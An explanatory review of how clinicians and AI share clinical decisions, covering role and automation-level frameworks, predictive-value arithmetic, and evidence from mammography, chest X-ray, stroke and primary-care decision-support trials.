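# How clinicians and AI share clinical decisions: screening, decision support, autonomous routine tasks and cognitive extension

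## Four roles for AI in clinical decisions

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns patient data, such as scans, blood results, monitor signals and written notes, into something a clinician or hospital can act on: a risk score, a suspected diagnosis, a suggested dose or a drafted order. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. MYCIN, from the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for severe infections by applying if-then rules that its makers wrote by hand, but few systems of its kind reached everyday use. In the 2010s, hospitals moved to electronic records and developers turned to machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases instead of following written rules. Large language models (LLMs), which came later, are trained on text and can read records, answer questions and draft advice.

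How accurate a model is and how a hospital should use it are separate matters. Somebody has to settle whether a clinician sees the output, at what moment, and whether anything reaches the patient before a clinician has agreed to it. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review of AI in intensive care units, describe four arrangements:

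- Case prioritisation. The AI scores cases so that clinicians see some of them sooner, or so that more people read them. Clinicians still decide every case.
- Decision support. The AI gives a finding, warning or recommendation, and a clinician accepts, changes or rejects it.
- Autonomous task. The AI completes a narrow, low-risk task without a clinician approving each case beforehand.
- Cognitive extension. The AI gathers, filters and connects information as part of the clinician's own reasoning, while the clinician keeps the complex reasoning, the ethical judgement and the contact with the patient.

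Hadweh and colleagues propose the four roles among the future directions at the end of their review, and their wording is cautious throughout: AI "may" screen, "may eventually" act alone, and "could" become a cognitive extension. They did not test whether the roles cover every clinical tool, or whether two people would assign the same tool to the same role. They expect the details to come from research on team cognition (the knowledge and communication through which a team coordinates) and adaptive automation (automation whose share of the work changes during operation). The roles are still a useful vocabulary, because most clinical AI now in use or on trial fits at least one of them.

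### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists had faced the same problem decades earlier in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the scheme most often borrowed from them. It splits any job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

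Parasuraman and colleagues based the degrees on an older ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At the bottom, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the human approves; one step higher, the human has only a limited time to veto it. At the top, the computer acts and ignores the human. Rating a whole machine with one number would be misleading. An ordinary bedside monitor, for example, collects heart rate and oxygen level automatically, does a crude analysis (an alarm sounds when a value crosses a limit), and neither chooses nor carries out any treatment.

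Hadweh and colleagues do not match their roles to these four functions, but the match is not hard to make.

| Role | Gathering | Analysis | Choice of action | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case prioritisation | AI | AI scores the case | AI orders the queue; clinician decides the case | AI moves the queue; clinician does the rest |
| Decision support | AI and clinician | AI, then clinician | AI may propose; clinician chooses | Clinician |
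| Autonomous task | AI | AI | AI, within set limits | AI, within set limits |
| Cognitive extension | Mostly AI | AI and clinician together | Clinician | Clinician |

The autonomous task differs from decision support in the two right-hand columns, and that difference is a real increase in the AI's autonomy. Cognitive extension gives the AI no power over choice or execution, so the four roles are not listed in order of increasing autonomy.

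Cognitive extension differs from decision support in when the software enters the clinician's thinking. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, distinguish "assistance", where a person reviews an output and accepts or rejects it, from "augmentation", where the software supports the reasoning itself, for instance by laying out several choices with the pros and cons of each. They think most so-called decision support is mislabelled because it hands the doctor a finished conclusion, which competes with the doctor's judgement and does little to support it. They also recommend choosing the degree of automation separately for each activity, much as Parasuraman and colleagues did.

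Two other proposals make a similar separation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and aviation specialists, plots the level of automation against the clinician's agency. A hospital can have high levels of both, which the paper recommends, or high automation and a clinician who has stopped paying attention. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical AI along eight dimensions, and lists the authority a hospital assigns to an AI separately from the layer of human reasoning at which the AI enters. All of these papers are conceptual, and none measured whether clinicians reason better when the software enters earlier. But the distinction seems sound, because an LLM that summarizes ten years of notes automates a lot of work while holding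 no authority, and a single autonomy score can't represent that combination.

Software that has no authority over a clinical decision can still influence it. A doctor can reject a bad recommendation, but cannot take an old allergy into account if the software left it out and the doctor never learns of the omission.

The scheme from 2000 also has critics. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that their predictions often fail to match observations outside the laboratory. An intensive care unit is surely such a system. The four functions are useful for recording who does what, but much less useful for predicting how a tired registrar will behave on a night shift.

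### The A0 to A4 gradient

Several groups have since built scales for medicine in particular. One of the newest is by Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, who had in mind systems that can now prepare orders, message patients and start workflows of many steps. Their gradient has five levels. For a patient whose potassium is falling, the levels might look like this:

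- A0, informational support: the software charts the fall.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends a replacement dose.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it writes the order, complete and ready to send, and the order waits for a doctor's approval.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it places the order itself, within limits that the hospital has set, and nobody approves that particular dose beforehand.
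- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it keeps the potassium in range over several days, ordering new tests and changing the plan as results come in.

One of the two most important steps is from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the software produces words or numbers, and a doctor who agrees must still write the order, which means going through the drug, dose and route again. Above it, the order already exists and a click releases it. Because the doctor no longer has to write the order, nothing forces a second look, so Liu and Liu require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

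The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. People still exercise authority by setting limits beforehand and checking results afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the move from predictive models to AI agents, draws the same line, treating drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency. It also argues that human oversight does most good before an action that is dangerous or hard to undo, and least as a nominal sign-off at the end.

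Lawmakers have begun to make a similar distinction. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law on clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft has three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act first and have the provider check afterwards, as long as it follows an approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no real check by a clinician. Utah's assistive class would apparently include everything from A0 to A2, so the draft marks the delegation boundary but not the action-enablement boundary.

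Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action together, within the hospital workflow where they are used, rather than to a product, because one product can do many things. The same assistant may summarise a record, suggest a diagnosis and renew a prescription, and one hospital may require a signature for the renewal where another does not. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the related point that even a very capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve everything before it happens. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives a procedure for classifying tasks. A hospital first divides its workflow into units such as summarising, medication review or triage, then assigns each unit a tier based on its risk, how easily someone can check the output, how urgent it is, and how much it depends on a physician's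 knowledge of the context.

The gradient is no better tested than the four roles. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and invented scenarios, which they say illustrates the reasoning but does not show that any delegated action is safe. They want independent researchers to find out whether different people assign the same levels and how much the scheme costs to run. They do not treat A4 as a goal, and a task may rightly stay at A1 or A2.

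### One chest X-ray model in four roles

Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show something abnormal. The hospital can use the score in four ways.

AI can reorder a radiologist's reading list. If two hundred films are waiting, the software moves those with high scores to the top, and the radiologist reads all two hundred. If the model gives a collapsed lung a low score, that patient waits longer than they should, perhaps dangerously so, but a person still looks at the film. Where this arrangement falls on the gradient depends on the action in question, because the software reorders the queue without anyone's approval but plays no part in the diagnosis.

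The AI can advise the radiologist by showing a score on the screen, probably with a mark over the suspicious area. The radiologist then writes the report. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes sequential workflows, in which the radiologist forms a view before seeing the output, from concurrent ones, in which the output is there from the start. The radiologist may dismiss a correct warning or fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

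The AI can clear normal films alone. The hospital sets a very low cut-off, films that score below it get a normal report without a radiologist's review, and radiologists read the rest. If the AI misses a tumour on a film it clears, the patient goes home undiagnosed. The AI also has two roles in this arrangement, since it acts alone on some films and leaves people to decide the others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* argues for roughly this mixture.

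AI can also assemble the patient's history beside the image. For example, after a model marks a possible nodule in the right upper lung, an LLM connected to the records fetches earlier films of that area, a note about childhood tuberculosis, the smoking history and last month's blood results. The radiologist checks whether the shadow was there in 2022 and continues to reason about the case, without having to accept or reject a verdict from the AI. The weakness of this approach is that the software may fail to fetch something relevant.

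The model is the same in all four cases, and a laboratory test would find the same accuracy in each. Safavi-Naini and colleagues conclude from their framework that validation in one setting gives little evidence about another. That is probably too strong, since a model that cannot tell pneumonia from a healthy lung will be useless in every setting. But they are right that the consequences of each mistake change completely with the role, and an accuracy figure alone does not measure those consequences.

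### Sensitivity, specificity, base rate and predictive value

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Both depend on the test's cut-off, and moving the cut-off normally raises one and lowers the other. The base rate is the share of tested people who have the condition. A clinician who has a test result needs to know its predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not.

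Predictive value depends on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical X-ray model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients in three different places.

| Base rate | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Well, cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
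|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (screening) | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% (general clinic) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 30% (specialist ward) | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 | 79% | 95.5% |

Every row uses the same test, but one in twelve flags is true in screening, compared with about four in five on the specialist ward.

Which column matters most depends on the role. A hospital that uses the model to reorder its list is mostly concerned with false flags, because they move healthy patients up the queue. A hospital that lets the model clear films alone should look at the missed cases. In the general clinic, the model would clear 820 films, ten of them wrongly, and no radiologist would see those ten. If the model only reordered the list, a radiologist would read them later in the day. A high negative predictive value is also less impressive where disease is rare. At a base rate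 of 1%, a program that called every film normal would have a negative predictive value of 99%.

Hadweh and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals had deployed widely to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers checked it. The researchers found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed about two of every three patients with sepsis, and about 88 of every 100 patients it flagged did not have it, so a nurse who learns to ignore its alarms is behaving reasonably.

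### Where the evidence lies

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent overview of the research. It is a scoping review, so it charts what researchers have studied and does not calculate one overall effect. Strong and colleagues went through 17,463 records from January 2015 to October 2025 and kept 140 studies. Of these, 88 concern diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions and planning, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work such as coding and note-writing. Some studies count in more than one group.

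In the typical diagnostic study, clinicians read a set of cases with and without AI, and the researchers compare the scores. Sixty-seven of the 88 studies compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI. Only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI did by itself, so readers of the other 31 can't tell whether the clinicians improved on the software's results. Accuracy was the most common main measure, followed by sensitivity and then time. These are short-term measures of a single task, and better scores may not mean fewer deaths or shorter hospital stays.

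Even among the 26 studies of treatment, where one would expect patient outcomes to be measured, only four defined success by what happened to patients in real care. One was a randomised trial of decision support for asthma, which measured flare-ups and asthma control. The other three covered sepsis alerts, coronary artery measurement, and surgical planning with augmented reality.

Strong and colleagues report that 121 of the 140 studies, about 86%, had positive findings, but they warn against treating that figure as a success rate. Each study chose its own outcome, and user acceptance counted alongside diagnostic performance, so a study showing only that doctors liked a tool could count as positive, as could one showing that a tool found more fractures. Many of the studies also took place in controlled settings.

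The review covers work to which humans and AI both contribute, which leaves a gap on autonomous tasks. Clinical trial registers are a better source for those. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. Rokach used language models to identify and sort most of them, so the counts are approximate. About 38% tested a model on past data, and another 21% ran one on current patients without letting it influence their care. Only 184, or roughly 2%, tested systems that could change a treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of those, 68% controlled blood glucose, a task with a continuous sensor, a numerical target and feedback within hours. These glucose trials provide very little evidence on whether software can safely clear X-rays alone.

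## Sorting and prioritising cases for clinicians

Case prioritisation covers two quite different interventions. In both, the hospital sets a threshold on the model's scores, and software sorts cases by whether they fall above or below it. The first intervention changes how much human reading a case gets, so that two radiologists read a suspicious mammogram but only one reads an unsuspicious one. The second changes only the order of reading, as with the list of two hundred chest X-rays. Researchers tend to call both "triage", which is unfortunate because only the first reduces the work. Each has now had a very large randomised trial, with very different results.

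### Changing how many people read a mammogram

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The second reading finds about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, according to one meta-analysis, but doubles the work in a specialty that is short of staff. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could pick out the women who need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

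In the study reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists were instructed to read the image before switching the marks on. For the top 1% of scores, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists always made the decision, and they could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues.

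Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,033 women as a safety check. The cancers that screening found in the AI group were spread very unevenly across the scores:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers. The radiologists knew the scores, which may have influenced where they found cancers, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

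If every examination is normally read twice, giving a share s of the women one reading instead cuts the number of readings by a fraction s/2, from 2N to (2 − s)N for N women. In the interim analysis s was 92%, which predicts a cut of 46%. Lång and colleagues reported 44.3% (46,345 readings against 83,231). The gap comes from consensus meetings, which they counted as readings and which AI did not make rarer. Excluding these meetings, which accounted for roughly 3,200 readings in each group, the cut is 46%. An earlier study by Balta and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, gave single readings only to examinations with scores of 1 to 7. If those were about 70% of examinations, the formula predicts a cut of 35%, and Balta and colleagues reported 32.6%.

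This formula doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. A program that assigned scores at random would save as many readings if the hospital still read 92% of the mammograms once. The 44% therefore depends on where the researchers put the threshold and isn't evidence that the software works. The saving also can't exceed half, because somebody still reads every image. Clearing images with no human reading would save more, but with a different risk. Nobody timed the radiologists, but Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 examinations an hour, the saving equals 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

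The AI's accuracy affects whether women come to harm when most of them lose their second reader. The full results suggest that they do not. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, and a radiologist could have seen many of them at the earlier screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*,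 found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening passed as non-inferior.

ecancer's press report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), makes a bolder claim, that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. There were 82 such cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of eleven among more than 100,000 women that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The claim about aggressive cancers rests on still smaller counts, 43 against 59, which Gommers and colleagues present only as description. The trial supports the claim that AI-supported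 screening is no worse than two radiologists and needs a little over half the readings, which is already a very good result.

Sensitivity differed significantly, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues could count only diagnosed cancers, so they calculated sensitivity as the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although randomisation should have made cancer about equally common in the two groups. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. Others of the 65 are cancers that ordinary screening would have caught a round or two later, and finding these earlier is the intended benefit. Some may be cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis,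 and it raises measured sensitivity just as much as useful early detection does.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (those still confined to the milk ducts, and the most likely to be harmless) than the control group, though it had nine more of intermediate grade. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that neither overdiagnosis nor death from breast cancer was an endpoint in any of the three MASAI analyses. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer later.

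MASAI also cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the marks. The AI group differed from the control group in at least three ways: most examinations had one reader, the readers knew the score, and the software marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring images. Removing a second reader would normally lower detection a little, yet detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000. This weakly suggests that the marks and visible scores led to the extra detections, while the sorting reduced the workload. A third group with sorting but no marks would have separated the two effects. A hospital that adopts the sorting without the marks cannot count on getting the same results.

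Other programmes have seen similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that Denmark's national programme cut reading by 33.5% after introducing AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the women or the radiologists may have contributed. MASAI has the stronger design but a narrow setting. All the reading took place at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

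### Changing the order of reading

Reordering a queue doesn't reduce the work in it, so some cases wait less only because others wait more. Suppose a pile of X-rays takes ten hours to read, so that the average X-ray waits five hours. If software moves a fifth of them to the front, those wait one hour on average and the rest wait six, which leaves the overall average at five. If the software flags half of the pile instead, the flagged X-rays wait two and a half hours on average and the others seven and a half. Prioritisation therefore works best when the software flags few cases and flags the right ones. It doesn't help a department that reads every X-ray within minutes, because there is no queue to reorder.

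The LungIMPACT trial tested reordering where there was a long queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 general practitioner (GP)-requested chest X-rays at five NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. The AI program qXR examined every X-ray. On randomly chosen weekdays, it also notified the reading list when it detected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray at once. On the other days, staff kept to the usual order. They could see the AI's marks on both kinds of day, so the comparison isolates the effect of prioritisation. MASAI could not isolate the effect of sorting in this way.

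| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ. The 53-day figure is longer than the 46 days to diagnosis because it includes many patients who had a CT scan, a far more detailed X-ray image, for an unrelated reason months later, so the researchers also looked at scans within 14 days.

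The faster reports achieved so little because waiting for a report was a small part of the pathway, about two days (47 hours) of the 46 days to diagnosis, or roughly 4%. If AI had made every report instantaneous and changed nothing else, patients would have gained only those two days. It actually saved 13 hours, or a little over 1%. The comparison is approximate, because the 47 hours is a median over all the X-rays and the 46 days is a median over patients with cancer. Woznitza and colleagues had chosen the size of their trial to detect an improvement of ten days, which reordering could have produced only if a quick report led to something further, such as a CT scan before the patient went home.

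The national pathway for lung cancer calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Same-day scans were rare in the trial. Among more than 93,000 X-rays, hospitals managed 88 on days with prioritisation and 84 on days without. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it. The next steps were telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and holding the specialists' meeting.

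An earlier trial without AI had given the researchers good reason to hope for more. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest from general practice*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomised sessions at one London hospital. In half of the sessions, a specially trained radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left the department. Patients with lung cancer in those sessions received a diagnosis after a median of 32 days, compared with 63 days in the standard sessions.

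LungIMPACT and the earlier trial both sped up reporting, but only the earlier trial sped up diagnosis, probably because its hospital offered a same-day CT scan to everyone in the immediate group whose X-ray looked suspicious. These patients were still in the building, so nobody had to write to them, wait for a reply and find another appointment. The AI notification in LungIMPACT did not come with this arrangement. Faster reporting cannot explain the 31-day gain in the earlier trial, because the median report took only one hour in the control group and less than an hour in the immediate group. That trial included only 49 cancers, so the true gain may be much smaller.

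The hospitals in LungIMPACT never built the fast route that would have made the AI's flag useful, so some would say the trial was not a fair test. Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring such a route but decided against it, because the trial would then have measured the new route and not the prioritisation. I think they were right. They conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder chest X-rays from general practice in this setting, and that a flag should instead lead to immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, to a prepared set of further tests.

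A second randomised study, RADICAL, comes closer to this. It introduced the same qXR software in stages across nine hospitals in Glasgow. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff beforehand and 14 of them again afterwards. The staff thought that flagged patients now got a CT scan within days, and one patient with lung cancer described having a scan after three or four days and treatment within three weeks. Staff in Glasgow also called patients back quickly for the scan, so the reading order was not the only change. These are impressions, though, and the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* lists four of the project's six papers as still being written. Measured times to CT from Glasgow would be a useful test of whether flagging X-rays works when patients can also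 get a scan quickly.

### Alerts for stroke and brain haemorrhage

Reordering is more likely to help in an emergency, where the whole pathway lasts hours and the queue can take up much of it. When someone bleeds inside the skull, for example, most of the growth in the pool of blood happens within 6 to 24 hours, according to *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025). A radiologist needs about 13 minutes to read a head CT with a haemorrhage, but the same paper cites a median of 4.2 hours between the order for an emergency CT and the final report. Reading takes up about 5% of that time, and much of the rest is spent waiting for the scanner or a radiologist.

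The reported reductions in time are large. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes a hospital where the median time to detect a haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19 after it introduced AI. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection and volume* (2025) includes a study by Petry and colleagues in which the average hospital stay for patients with a haemorrhage fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after the hospital adopted an AI worklist. It is difficult to know how much of this to credit to the software, because hospitals change many things from one year to the next and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the AI's.

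An early result helps only if somebody acts on it. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports that the AI's result was ready about 59 minutes before the radiologist's. An alert could save at most that much time, and it will save less if the doctor is busy with another patient. The software also performed somewhat worse during night shifts, which is a drawback because delays outside normal hours are one of the main reasons for wanting it.

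The best evidence concerns strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy), and patients do better the sooner this begins. In a randomised trial from 2023, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, hospitals introduced software that looks for blocked arteries on the scan. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the software. Hospitals aim to start treatment within 90 minutes of arrival, so the software saved about 12% of the target time, proportionally ten times the saving from LungIMPACT's 13 hours.

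Unlike a reordered reading list, the stroke software also alerts the people who will treat the patient, and several teams have to assemble before a thrombectomy can start. In that respect it is more like the same-day CT scans in London than the notifications in LungIMPACT.

Newer stroke studies found effects in the same direction, but their designs are weaker. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated before one American hospital installed an alert system with 138 treated afterwards, and found that treatment started sooner in the later group. However, the hospital installed the system in July 2020, when the pandemic was also changing emergency care, and one of the researchers worked for the software's maker. I would therefore give more weight to the 11-minute result.

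### Missed cases, false alarms and relaxed readers

Reordering makes ill patients with low scores wait longer, because every case the AI flags goes ahead of them, including false alarms. In LungIMPACT, 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI had classified as normal, which gives some idea of how often this can happen.

| AI | Radiology report | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
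|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

These figures combine the days with and without prioritisation, so they do not measure the harm from reordering. They suggest, however, that a human reader limits the delay when the AI misses an abnormality. Diagnosis came only 12 days later when the reader alone caught the abnormality than when both did, and with 22 patients that difference may be due to chance. The long delays came when the report was normal. For the 53 patients in the third row, the AI had flagged something on the X-ray but the reader had reported nothing abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues are studying those cases further and know of only a few in which the reader had made a definite error.

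Prioritisation may have had another drawback that nobody measured. The typical report came 13 hours sooner on prioritisation days, although reordering a fixed pile of films cannot shorten the average wait. When films keep arriving, a new order can shorten the median wait while a few films wait much longer. Alternatively, staff may have worked harder on these X-rays and let other work wait. The trial excluded X-rays of inpatients and emergency patients, which the same radiologists often read, so its results would not show delays to those X-rays.

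How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag leads to. In MASAI, 13 of every 14 women with a score of 10 had no cancer that the radiologists could find, but the flag only gave them a second reading, which every woman in the control group had too. Radiologists were also willing to overrule the software. At the interim analysis, they had recalled 189 of the 490 women in the extra-high-risk group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

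A flag that interrupts somebody takes more of their time. In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiology report disagreed about something on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Expert reviewers looked at 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, about 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which equals the 4,994 plus the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) For opacities alone (hazy white areas on the lung), the reviewers judged 11,284 flags to be wrong, about one for every eight X-rays in the trial. The people reading the X-rays said they could dismiss most false flags quickly.

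One Glasgow radiologist found this harder, and told Steel and colleagues about setting aside X-rays of young people for a second opinion only because the AI had called part of the lung abnormal. Without the AI, the radiologist would have reported them as normal. Each second opinion took up two people's time on a healthy patient. A reader who has dismissed many false flags may also dismiss the next one too quickly, which Woznitza and colleagues call the "cry wolf" problem. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, heard a related worry at the LungIMPACT hospitals, where staff expected overcautious flags to send more people for CT scans. They were also told that the value of prioritisation varied with how busy the department was, as one would expect with any queue.

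A hospital can reduce false alarms by limiting which findings trigger a flag. The qXR software looks for 29 kinds of abnormality, including some, such as an enlarged heart, that are not reasons to suspect lung cancer. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (2026), from the RADICAL project, used the first 1,000 X-rays from each of Glasgow's three sectors to work out which findings should trigger an urgent flag. As with any cut-off, using fewer triggers shortens the urgent queue but leaves more cancers in the slower one.

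The last drawback, and the hardest to detect, is that a radiologist who knows that an image has a low score may look at it less carefully. Lång and colleagues wanted some of this effect in MASAI. They showed readers the scores to make them less ready to suspect cancer in low-risk women, where nearly every suspicion is false, and more ready in high-risk women. But a reader who becomes less suspicious will also miss a few real cancers. Such misses should show up as interval cancers, and the AI group had no more of these overall. However, a rise among women with low scores could have been offset by a fall among women with high ones. A low score doesn't rule out cancer either. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

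Lång and colleagues also warn of automation bias, in that readers may come to rely on the AI more as they get used to it. MASAI was in some ways well protected against this. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they read without AI in about half their sessions. A hospital that adopts the system for every woman loses this practice at reading without AI, as well as the control group that would reveal a decline in performance. One remedy would be to send a small random sample of low-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist who cannot see the score. Sampling 2% of examinations would reduce the saving by about one percentage point.

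## Advice that a clinician accepts or rejects

Decision support affects a patient only if a clinician acts on the AI's warning or recommendation. By contrast, when AI scores set the order of an X-ray queue, a low-scoring X-ray waits longer whatever the radiologist thinks of the score. The effect of decision support therefore depends on whether clinicians follow good advice and recognise bad advice, as well as on whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Recent studies in Kenya and Nigeria recorded both whether the advice was right and what clinicians did with it.

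### From the trigger to the patient

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, works during a visit:

1. The clinical officer types into the electronic record. Each time they leave one of five fields (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the record calls the model in the background.
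2. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives everything typed so far, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. It does not see or hear the patient.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.
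4. The officer then changes the entry or leaves it alone. A change sets off a new check.
5. The patient gets whatever the officer finally orders.

Small decisions about timing made a large difference to whether clinicians used the advice, and they caused problems that a more knowledgeable model would not have solved. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button and choose a topic, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In a prototype without the green tick, clinicians waited for alerts that never came. In another, acknowledging one red alert counted as leaving a field, so the software immediately checked the half-finished notes and produced another red alert.

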